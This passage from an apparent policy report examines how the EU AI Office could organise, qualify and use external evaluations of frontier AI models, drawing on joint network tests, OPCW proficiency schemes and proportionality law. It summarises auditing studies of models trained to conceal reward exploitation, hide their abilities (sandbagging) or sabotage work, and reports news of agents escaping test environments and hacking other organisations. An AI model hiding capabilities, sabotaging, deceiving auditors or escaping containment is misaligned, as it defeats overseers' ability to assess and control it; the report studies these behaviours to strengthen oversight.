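Combining the results was also difficult. The July 2025 report has 70 named contributors, and two of its inconsistencies would matter in a regulatory file. The chapter on Farsi gives the larger agent's English pass rate as 57%, while the chapter on French gives it as 60%. The detailed hacking results show that high temperatures hurt model E, but the summary of key findings names model F. Neither error changes the report's broad conclusions, but a provider facing a regulator's order would find them, so the regulator needs one person responsible for checking the final text against the data.

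#### Since July 2025

The network does not appear to have published a joint test since then. Adan and colleagues looked for one up to October 2026 and found none. The network has instead worked on written guidance. According to UK AISI, its members planned to write more after meeting in Seoul in July 2026, particularly on agents.

Two members, South Korea and Singapore, continued on their own. They tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, as described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). They used the same 12 tasks but separate test environments. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

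### Who designed the tests and who ran them

The reports list many participants, but taking part could mean anything from leading an exercise to checking translations. Adan and colleagues used the published documents to code each institute's role in each exercise. With ten institutes and three exercises, this gave them 29 records rather than 30, because the United States did not take part in July 2025.

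They separate two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what to test and how, including which harms count, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs. They also divide design authority into setting the rules of an evaluation and contributing material, such as tasks or translations, under someone else's rules.

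| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

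In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs. For the July 2025 exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and the tools for them, but Singapore ran the tasks and scored them by its own method. Canada translated prompts, reviewed responses and wrote the analysis for Farsi and, in February 2025, Cantonese. Canada is a rich country, so money alone can't explain which institutes run the models.

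The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members to run the hacking tests in July 2025. Records show no part in designing them, which puts the AI Office in the opposite position to Kenya. Adan and colleagues call this "execution without design". It suits a regulator that buys its tests from contractors, as long as its staff understand the tests well enough to notice when one goes wrong.

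An evaluator that can't run a model can't investigate a strange result on its own. In the November 2024 pilot, the three institutes found the faults in their maths scores by comparing their own runs. An institute that had only written the questions or checked the answers could have asked for another run, but someone else would have decided whether to do it.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that those with authority over design but not infrastructure were at most partly independent. They acknowledge that this follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. They want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the model and to lead at least one part of the work.

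#### What the documents can't settle

The reports describe the leading institutes' work in more detail than the other institutes' work. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are blank. An institute with no recorded model runs may still have done some. The documents also don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models but couldn't, or preferred to concentrate on languages.

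The documents sometimes disagree. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, names Japan as one of the leaders in July 2025, while Adan and colleagues record Japan as a contributor. The department also says that Australia drew on researchers from five other organisations, including two university and government research groups, so a single entry in the table may represent a small network. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which should resolve some of these uncertainties.

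The argument that participants lacked control looks weaker for the February 2025 tests than for the July ones. Both models in February's language tests were available to download, and Singapore put the prompts and its software online. Kenya or Canada could have repeated the tests without anyone's permission if they had the computing power. One of the two agents tested in July was a closed model, so repeating those tests would have depended on its provider.

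Adan and colleagues also observe that automated scoring in July was least reliable for the languages of participants with the least control over infrastructure. They do not claim that one caused the other, and the evidence for a link is thin. Kiswahili fits the pattern, but Hindi does not, because Singapore, which led that part of the exercise, did the Hindi analysis itself. In February automated scoring was least reliable for Japanese, although Japan was a co-leader, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. Differences in training data and in the markers are at least as likely to be the cause. Evaluators should still check an automated marker separately in every language they use it for.

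### Three ways to organise an urgent evaluation

Suppose the AI Office learns that a provider will release a much stronger model in four weeks. The office wants to know how much the model could help with hacking and biological weapons, and whether it might escape human control. The office could appoint one lead evaluator with many contributors, have several evaluators run the same tests in parallel, or assign each risk to a specialist.

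The joint exercises suggest that joint testing is slow. The pilot took up to two months, even though it used a public model and ordinary benchmarks. The exercise on agents was scheduled for April to July 2025, according to slides by Korea AISI. The 20 business days suggested in the Code of Practice would take up the whole four weeks, even if access worked from the first day.

#### One lead with many contributors

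With a single lead, the provider has to arrange access only once and trust only one organisation with it. The lead runs every test and sends the transcripts to the contributors to check.

Extra people help most with checking the records. The tests of data leaks and fraud in July 2025 produced about 2,800 records (156 tasks, nine languages and two agents). If each took ten minutes to review, one person would need nearly 12 working weeks, but 12 people could finish in a week. Translation is just as easy to divide among people, though it is slow when the tasks include computer code, and four weeks is probably too short to start on a new language.

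Any mistake by the lead affects all the results. Contributors might notice an odd transcript, but they could not run the model themselves to find out why. The provider may also refuse to let the transcripts leave the lead's premises, which would remove much of the benefit of having contributors.

#### Parallel replication

If two evaluators run the same tests separately, a difference between their scores can expose a fault in one of the set-ups. However, the provider has to give both evaluators access, the computing bill doubles, and somebody has to explain any differences before the deadline. The pilot's teams could freely exchange logs from a public model, but they might not be able to do so with an unreleased one.

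A second team usually doesn't need to repeat a whole test to find a fault. Singapore's faulty settings lowered its maths score by 6.3 percentage points. If a second team had rerun 50 of the same questions with correct settings, it could have expected about three answers to change from wrong to right, with roughly a 96% chance that at least one would change. Three questions are far too few to estimate a score, but reading their logs would probably have revealed the fault.

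The evaluators also need a rule for disagreements they can't resolve in time. Suppose one team reports a 12% success rate at hacking and the other reports 30%. They should first check whether the extra successes are genuine. If they are, the AI Office should use the 30% figure, because the first team may just have failed to elicit the model's full ability.

#### A specialist for each risk

The AI Office's tender comes closest to this arrangement, with a separate contract for each risk. The AI Evaluator Forum wants something similar for embedded evaluations.

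Specialists who already have tests can start quickest. Scale AI, an American company, developed a set of 600 chemistry questions with CAISSI and has used it on about 30 leading models, FedScoop reports. It could presumably test another model within days. Specialists also know how models tend to fail in their field, which saves time on elicitation.

But a specialist may be busy, or may have worked for the provider too recently to be acceptable, and then nobody can replace it. It is also hard for anyone else to check its work. And some risks may be missed because two specialists each leave them to the other. If an agent hacks its way out of a test environment, the hacking team might regard this as loss of control, while the loss-of-control team assumes that the hacking team is covering it.

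The AI Office should not try to combine the findings into a single score, because that could make a model that is harmless in biology but dangerous in hacking look moderately dangerous. According to UK AISI, the network's members agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and that the main findings should make sense to non-specialists.

#### A combination for the four weeks

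A mixture would probably work best for this request. Specialists would supply the tests and interpret the results. The AI Office would lead on everything the tests have in common: access, the exact model version, the logs and the report format. A second team would rerun a small sample from each test.

In the first week, the office would set up access while the specialists tried their tests on a similar model. They would run the tests in the second and third weeks, and the second team would start its sample as early as possible to leave time to correct a bad setting. The fourth week would be for reading transcripts, settling differences and writing up. The office would have to treat reassuring results as provisional, because testing would last about ten business days, half of what the Code suggests, and there would be no time for a new human uplift study.

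Most of this depends on work done before the request arrives. The specialist for each risk needs a named deputy in case of a conflict of interest, and both need contracts and security checks in place. The AI Office's staff have run other people's hacking tests once, in July 2025, but they used public models and had months to prepare. They could rehearse on a downloadable model with a four-week limit, and leave out one specialist without warning to see whether the deputy can take over.

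## Checking evaluators against known answers

A rehearsal can show whether a group of evaluators would meet a deadline, but not whether their answers would be right. Other fields check this for laboratories in two ways. In accreditation, an outside body reviews a laboratory's procedures, such as how it trains staff, maintains equipment and keeps records. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the laboratory samples whose correct answers only the organiser knows, then marks the results.

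An evaluator could win accreditation but fail a proficiency test, or the reverse. One evaluator might have secure servers, clear written methods and a log of every run, yet prompt models so clumsily that it brings out only half of what they can do. Another might find the hidden fault in every test model but keep no record of which version it examined, so a provider could easily dispute its findings.

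### How chemical weapons laboratories qualify

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, uses a network of designated laboratories to analyse samples from inspections and alleged attacks. Any laboratory in a member country can seek designation, and the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes separate schemes for environmental and biomedical samples.

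The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out what a laboratory needs for the environmental scheme:

- valid accreditation for analysing chemical warfare agents and related compounds, not just for chemistry in general;
- participation in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests;
- three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three tests.

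To stay in the network, a chemical weapons testing laboratory must normally take a proficiency test every calendar year. Participants get 15 days to identify suspicious compounds in six samples, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*.

The organisers of the 58th test, which ended in March 2026, planted seven chemicals, and the OPCW (2026) published every laboratory's result. Twelve of the 25 regular participants got an A, which required reporting all seven chemicals with enough data to support each one. Eight got a B, three got a C and two got a D.

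Laboratories mostly lost marks for weak proof rather than wrong answers. Of the 13 that missed an A, ten had named all seven chemicals but had not supplied enough data for at least one of them. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven but got a D because its data were insufficient for every one. This is the right standard for a regulator to copy, because the European Commission could not defend an order against a provider if the order relied on an answer that nobody could check, even a correct one.

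A laboratory that makes a mistake must send the OPCW a report on the cause and what it has done in response before it can enter the next test. The OPCW also grades the two laboratories that help run the test, one by helping to prepare the samples and the other by helping to evaluate the results. The OPCW's own laboratory is accredited to run proficiency tests.

#### Losing and regaining status

In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were temporarily suspended. It did not name the suspended laboratories in its list, but exactly four, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, had a C or D among their three latest grades. Each had needed accreditation to become designated, so sound procedures had not guaranteed good results.

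Good results in one test are not enough either. A Slovak military laboratory got an A in the 58th test but is not on the list.

The rules used to be simpler and stricter. Under the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (1998), a laboratory lost its designation if it got a C or worse, got a second B within three tests, skipped a year or lost its accreditation. A laboratory removed for its test results had to do well in three consecutive tests to return. Under guidelines from 2000, the OPCW can suspend a laboratory instead of withdrawing its designation. A suspended laboratory receives no real samples but can do other work for the organisation. Suspension seems a sensible compromise in fields with few specialists, including AI.

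### Planted samples in real cases

Anyone who knows they are taking a test can make a special effort. The OPCW avoids this by hiding tests with known answers in real casework.

In the procedure the OPCW described in about 2014, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. The inspected country keeps one for reference, the inspectors use two on site, and they reserve five for off-site analysis. If off-site analysis is needed, at least two designated laboratories do it. Agreement between them makes a mistake less likely, but both could make the same mistake.

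The organisation therefore also sends control samples, to which it has added chemicals it chose. Under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), it checks whether the laboratory identified these chemicals and wrote a satisfactory report. If the laboratory did both, and the case took at least as much work as a proficiency test, the organisation can give it an A for the next test. Member countries introduced this rule because laboratories with real cases found the compulsory tests a heavy burden.

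Control samples caused some confusion in 2018, after a poisoning in Salisbury, England. Four laboratories analysed samples for the OPCW, and public statements then mentioned a precursor of BZ, a different toxic agent. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) explained that the precursor came from the control sample and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Two laboratories had correctly reported it.

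An AI regulator could face the same problem. If an evaluator found a planted fault in a test model and somebody leaked the finding, the public might think a real product was dangerous. The regulator should deposit the answers with a third party beforehand so it can prove the fault was planted.

The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories worked on a case, and it does not give their full reports to member countries. This protects the laboratories' identities, but outsiders have to trust the OPCW's summary. AI evaluators could hardly remain anonymous, because readers need to know who they are to judge their ties to the provider.

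### Reference laboratories and a worked score

In EU food testing, an EU reference laboratory for a given field, such as salmonella or pesticide residues, gives national reference laboratories methods and runs comparative tests to see whether they get consistent results. The national laboratories then support the laboratories that test food in their own countries. The AI Office's contractors do part of this job by writing tests and standard procedures, but the tender does not require them to check whether other evaluators can use those tests properly.

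Comparative tests often use a z-score, which is the difference between a participant's result and the reference value, divided by an accepted standard deviation. Suppose the organisers of an AI test set a reference value of 50% for a model's success rate at certain hacking tasks, and accept a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An evaluator reports 38%:

z = (38 − 50) / 5 = −2.4

By the usual convention, a score from −2 to 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or above or −3 or below is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable. This result is questionable, so the evaluator should look for a cause, such as a poor prompt or a broken tool.

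The low score could just be bad luck. If the evaluator made 100 independent attempts and the true rate was 50%, it would get 38 or fewer successes about 1% of the time. With ten equally good evaluators, the chance that at least one would score that low is about 10%. One questionable score is therefore a good reason to retest an evaluator, but not to penalize it.

A high score is harder to interpret. A chemist who reports too much of a substance is as wrong as one who reports too little. But an AI evaluator that reports 62%, a z-score of +2.4, may have found better prompts than the organisers did. If its extra successes are genuine, the reference value needs correcting.

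### Planting a hidden trait

The organisers of the 58th test knew that thiodiglycol was one of the chemicals in the samples because they had put it there, and it will still be the same molecule by the 100th test. AI models, however, change every few months, and nobody knows a model's true success rate at hacking.

Organisers can manage the first difference by keeping a fixed copy of a downloadable model and giving it to every evaluator, though they will need newer models later to check that evaluators' skills are up to date. They can deal with the second by training a model to have a particular trait and asking evaluators to find it.

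In the best-known trial of this kind, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scores models' answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). Four human teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

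Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model and described its behaviour in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model adds film recommendations and needless decimal places to its answers because its training documents claimed that the scoring software rated such answers higher. An evaluator has to work out that these habits, which anyone might notice, have a common cause.

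Access affected the original trial. One audit studied the model's internal activity with a tool trained partly on the documents used to plant the objective. An outside evaluator could do this only if the provider shared its training data. Another method, which required only sending the model text and reading what it wrote next, produced relevant information in about 11% of samples from the original model but almost none from the copy. So a method that works on one planted trait may fail on a very similar one.

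Three later trials used more models:

| Trial | Models | Who investigated, and with what access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ability, December 2025 | Two that hid their ability, three benign | One team of three or four people, with the weights; later they could also train the models | One of five right, then two of five |
| Sabotage, January 2026 | Three saboteurs, two benign | One researcher, with transcripts and reports from an AI agent | Five of five right |
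| Fourteen hidden traits, February 2026 | 56, each with one trait | An AI agent, with chat alone or one of 12 extra tools | Right in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

#### Why the results differ so much

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these trials, led by Britain's AI Security Institute. The main difficulty was the harmless models, some of which had odd habits that made them look suspicious. After 160 hours of combined work, the investigators suspected all three harmless models and cleared one of the two that were hiding their ability, naming it as the only model they were confident about releasing.

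In a second phase of 80 hours, the evaluators could also train the models. Showing a model one correct answer to a test question was often enough to bring out its full ability. This let them catch the model they had earlier cleared, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. The evaluators also ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues think the evaluators would probably have judged two more models correctly if they had trained the models on the right tasks. An evaluator can therefore fail a proficiency test because of a short deadline as well as a lack of skill.

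In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to damage the company's work, for example by deleting data. These saboteurs made no effort to hide, which made them easier to catch. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to judge the models. The agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts had usually identified the sabotage by the other two, but the averages and summaries obscured this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

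That result is a good argument for testing a team together with its software, rather than the people or the software alone. It is weaker evidence about outside evaluators, because the researcher co-wrote the study and does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, although he did not know which models were which.

In AuditBench, the agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the traits. Its average across tools was 51.3% on one type of model and 22.2% on another, even though both types had the same 14 traits. An organiser could therefore make evaluators look good or bad by choosing how to train the test models. Scores from different rounds would be comparable only if the organiser had first measured how hard each model was to evaluate.

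AuditBench also does not penalize wrong guesses. The agent makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any one is right. None of the models are benign, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent would wrongly accuse a harmless one. This is reasonable for comparing tools, which is AuditBench's purpose, but it would be a mistake when choosing evaluators, because a false accusation can delay a harmless product and damage the regulator's credibility.

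### What a good score would prove

A trial with planted traits tests whether evaluators can search a model without knowing what they are looking for, choose between competing explanations and stop when they have enough evidence. If some of the models are benign, it also tests whether evaluators can avoid false alarms. Organisers can grade the evidence too. To win outright in the hidden-ability trial, investigators had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The OPCW similarly asks for data with each chemical reported.

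But planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes only a small part of a model, while a real problem could develop across more of it. Taylor and colleagues have a similar worry about hidden ability. Their two models and most of those in AuditBench were versions of Llama 3.3, which is much weaker than the models regulators worry about now. An evaluator could do well on these models and still be fooled by one that reasons about how to avoid detection.

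An evaluator that is excellent at finding hidden traits may know nothing about designing a human uplift study, estimating how much a model helps with a pathogen, or judging whether a company's monitors work, so these skills need separate tests. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that each evaluator qualify for particular kinds of work, as the OPCW's laboratories do for environmental or biomedical samples.

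An evaluator can be competent at using a method that isn't valid. Ten evaluators could all run a chemistry benchmark perfectly and get z-scores close to zero, but this would not show that the benchmark predicts who could make a weapon. Somebody has to establish that separately, for instance by comparing benchmark scores with the results of uplift studies.

#### Several rounds, some of them hidden

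One round with five models is too small to prove much. An evaluator that tossed a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. Suppose the organisers borrowed the OPCW's rule, with an A for five correct judgements, a B for four, and a requirement of three As or two As and a B. If each judgement were independent, the chance of passing would be:

| Accuracy on each model | Chance of passing |
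|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 83% |

The rule would exclude guessers and admit most excellent evaluators, but it would also reject many that are right four times out of five. That might be appropriate for an evaluator whose findings could take a model off the market, but it would be too strict for one that helps to write tasks. The three rounds would require 15 models, and the organisers would need new ones once evaluators had learned the answers. AuditBench has 56 such models, so it is possible to produce them in quantity, but those are already public.

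Even several good scores would not prove that an evaluator is independent, because it might search harder during a test than when a client is paying. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding some proficiency tests in routine work, so that evaluators do not know which cases are real. This is easiest when the evaluator can only query the model, because the organiser can put a modified model behind the same connection. An evaluator that can read a company's training records would probably notice the substitution. The provider would usually have to cooperate, and an evaluator would have good reason to object if its client knew about the test and could warn it or set a trap for it.

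Organisers also have to stop participants from looking up the answer, particularly when the evaluator uses AI agents. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes useful precautions from a trial in which an AI agent looked for planted flaws in medical prediction models. The researchers gave the agent a single tool for querying the models and made sure the tool's error messages revealed nothing about the flaw. They also kept every query and read those in which the agent tried to look inside the tool instead of using it.

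No institution yet has the job of running such tests for AI evaluators or accrediting the organisers. If one did, evaluators whose best work is confidential would gain the most, because they could show their skill without asking a client for permission to publish. The AI Office could count the results towards an evaluator's score for qualifications but should keep them out of the score for independence.

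## How much testing a regulator may demand and how it may use the results

Under EU law, anything the Commission demands must be proportionate to its aim, so it can't order every test that evaluators would like to run. Testing takes a provider time and money and can expose its secrets. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) turns this legal principle into a way of deciding how much testing is enough. Half of the paper's 22 authors work for the Commission, so it is a good guide to how the AI Office thinks, but the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) makes clear that it is not the office's official position.

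### Suitable, necessary and balanced

An evaluation is suitable if it reveals enough about the risk to be worth running. It should be realistic, rigorous, specific to the risk and sensitive to differences between models. A hacking test on which every leading model scores 98% isn't sensitive enough, because it can't separate the dangerous models from the rest.

An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would reveal as much. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, as well as intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or disruption to the provider's service.

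Even a suitable and necessary evaluation may be excessive if its burden clearly outweighs what it reveals. Lawyers call this comparison balancing. The same test could be reasonable for a model with worrying early results but excessive for one without them. Mougan and colleagues would also consider the provider's size and whether it caused its own difficulty. For example, a company that has already announced a launch date has weak grounds to complain that a four-week test would delay it.

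### Information against burden

Mougan and colleagues draw a curve for each testing method. Each point on a curve is one version of the test, for example with 50 tasks or 500, and shows how much that version reveals and how burdensome it is.

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model would help novices make a pathogen. It could use an automated set of questions, ask virologists to probe the model, or run a controlled trial in which only some participants can use the model. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for how much the office would learn from each method at three levels of spending.

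| Spending | Automated test | Expert probing | Human trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 35 | 10 | 0 |
| €200,000 | 45 | 65 | 15 |
| €2 million | 47 | 75 | 90 |

If the minimum for a suitable evaluation is 30, a €200,000 trial is unsuitable because it would have too few participants to show anything. A €2 million automated test is suitable but unnecessary, since expert probing reveals more for a tenth of the price. That leaves the automated test at €20,000, the experts at €200,000 and the trial at €2 million. Balancing means choosing among these three, which lie on the Pareto frontier because no cheaper option provides as much information as any of them.

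The paper's example compares three automated tests of whether criminals could use a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest and points the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up, while CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. Each test has versions that provide information the other two can't match at a lower cost, so each could be necessary, depending on how much information the regulator needs. The paper ranks the costs without giving figures, so a regulator can't yet use the curves to determine which test is necessary.

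#### Starting with the cheap test

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a light test and moving to heavier ones if the result is worrying or unclear. This saves a lot of money, but it can also miss more dangerous models. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that the three methods make these mistakes:

| Method | Cost per model | Dangerous models it flags | Harmless models it flags |
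|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | €20,000 | 95% | 50% |
| Expert probing | €200,000 | 90% | 20% |
| Human trial | €2 million | 90% | 5% |

If every model goes straight to a human trial, the evaluators miss 20 dangerous models and wrongly flag 40 harmless ones. If they test in stages and stop as soon as a model passes, the average cost falls from €2 million to €640,000 and only four harmless models end up flagged. But they miss 46 dangerous models, because each stage is another chance to let one through. (This assumes that the methods make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to miss the same models, the gap is smaller.)

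A screening test therefore needs to catch nearly every dangerous model, even if it also flags many safe ones. Mougan and colleagues would rule out a high risk only if the model fails the easy tasks "convincingly and unambiguously". This is the right condition because an evaluator that made little effort to elicit the model's capabilities could not meet it.

#### Who estimates the burden?

The provider knows most about what a test would cost it and has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Evaluators have a reason to understate the cost, particularly if they sell the more expensive test. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers to document the burden of their evaluations and compare it with that of alternatives, but they do not assign anyone the job of estimating a test's cost to the provider.

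Members of a network could help by reporting what similar tests cost elsewhere. If a provider estimated the burden of a trial at €5 million and two evaluators had run similar ones for €2 million, the AI Office could ask about the other €3 million. The difference might be revenue lost through a delayed launch, which is a real cost, though the provider is partly responsible for it.

The value of a test is harder to estimate, because nobody knows beforehand what it will reveal. Where the evidence is insufficient, Mougan and colleagues accept that somebody has to make a value judgement. They also give considerable weight to the precautionary principle, which binds EU authorities and favours further testing until the evaluators are confident enough. A small pilot would often be a sensible first step. If ten participants can't follow the instructions, the AI Office will have learned at little expense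 that the full trial needs a redesign.

EU courts give regulators some discretion over complex technical assessments that judges would be no better able to make. The Commission would be wise to record its reasons, and the cheaper options it rejected, before the test, because a court can hardly defer to unrecorded reasoning.

Providers may also want to challenge the terms of access before they comply. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that the March 2026 draft of the implementing regulation gave them no way to do so, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The final version did not add one. But the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access, and the provider could use this dialogue to propose a less burdensome test.

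### From a question to a fine

The AI Act and the implementing regulation set out these steps:

1. **Request for information.** The Commission states its purpose, what it wants to know, the deadline and the possible fines. It doesn't need to suspect a breach.
2. **Evaluation.** The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states, and then tests the model or has appointed experts do so.
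3. **Opening of proceedings.** The Commission formally starts a case that may end in a fine. It can use all its investigative powers before this point, and it can open a case without having evaluated anything.
4. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission tells the provider what it believes the provider did wrong.
5. **Response.** The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence.
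6. **Access to the file.** Once it has the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the evidence. Its named outside lawyers and technical experts normally see the unredacted documents.
7. **Decision.** The Commission closes the case or imposes a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

The March draft gave the provider as little as 14 days to respond. Even 21 days is too short to repeat a human trial, though it is long enough to rerun many automated tests. The provider can request an extension before the deadline, and the Commission should usually grant it when the dispute is about a measurement.

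The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific panel, and the regulation leaves it unclear whether an appointed expert's working notes count as internal. Either way, the Commission should put the evaluation's code, transcripts and scoring rules in the file, because without them the provider's technical experts could only guess whether a score came from the model or from a broken test.

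The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider gave it misleading information or the model's systemic risk has changed significantly.

### Evidence to investigate, restrict or fine

The law sets a different threshold for each step. The lowest is for the scientific panel, which can issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

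| Step | What the law requires | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Alert by the panel | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level | One credible test or incident |
| Evaluation | Insufficient information about compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | An unexplained gap in the provider's own tests |
| Urgent interim measure | An apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage | A release due next week without a compulsory risk assessment |
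| Order to reduce a risk | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | A checked result and a plausible route from it to harm |
| Order to restrict or withdraw a model | The order is "necessary and appropriate" | The same, with reasons why a milder order would fail |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent infringement | Records showing that the provider neglected a duty |

Article 93 sets a more specific threshold for making a provider reduce a risk than for making it take its model off the market. But the principle of proportionality also limits withdrawal, so the Commission can't require it if a better filter would solve the problem.

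Evidence that a model is dangerous does not show that its provider broke the law. A company might follow every rule and still release a model that turns out to help terrorists. The Commission could restrict that model but would have no grounds for a fine. A company that skipped its risk assessment could be fined even if its model proved harmless. An evaluation can support a fine by showing that a competent test would have found the danger before release. The evaluators would have to use the methods available at that time, so that the Commission does not punish the company for not knowing about later discoveries.

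#### Urgent measures

Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, such as stopping a provider from releasing a model. It can do so if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the rules (a prima facie finding) and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

The Commission could not use its power to impose interim measures against a dangerous model whose provider appeared to have complied with the Act, and would have to rely on Article 93 instead. A provider could also argue that legislators never gave the Commission this power, because it appears in the implementing regulation and not in the Act's articles on evaluations, measures and fines. The regulation also sets no maximum length for an interim measure.

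The Commission has long had a similar power in competition law but has rarely used it. The order described in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) was only the second under the current rules. It came in June 2026, six months after the Commission opened the case in December 2025, which would be too slow for a model due for release in four weeks. The AI rules may allow faster action, because they require a risk of serious damage, while competition law requires a risk of damage that is both serious and irreparable.

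A regulator that acts on weak evidence could be blocked in court and become reluctant to use the same power again. In 2001 an EU court suspended the European Commission's interim order against IMS Health, a pharmaceutical data company. The law firm Houthoff thinks this helped discourage the Commission from issuing another interim order until 2019 (*A rare show of force*).

### Where enforcement stands

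The Commission is still at the first step, having sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

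Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen later said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

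The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Virkkunen said the questions went out on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies don't always know what their agents are doing. A request for information can do little to uncover activity that a company hasn't noticed.

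On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had opened none by 6 December and was still assessing the companies' replies.

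Any case would begin with a dispute about whether the Act applies. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and some lawyers think the exemption covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official thinks the Act applies once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. This argument seems stronger because it concerns what the companies did rather than where the damage happened.

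Timing is another difficulty. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, but the best-known incidents took place or came to light in July. The companies could argue that only their conduct from that August date counts.

A new test of the models would settle little of this, because the Commission mainly needs records of what the companies knew about their test environments and what they did about it. An evaluation would be more useful for checking whether the new containment works, but the Commission would have to choose the experts carefully. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to a faulty configuration at Irregular, the security company that was Anthropic's testing partner. If so, an outside evaluator contributed to the incidents and could hardly investigate them for the Commission.

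Opening a case would not mean a quick fine. The Commission opened several cases under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, soon after the main duties began in 2023. Christoph notes that none led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously.

### When two competent evaluators disagree

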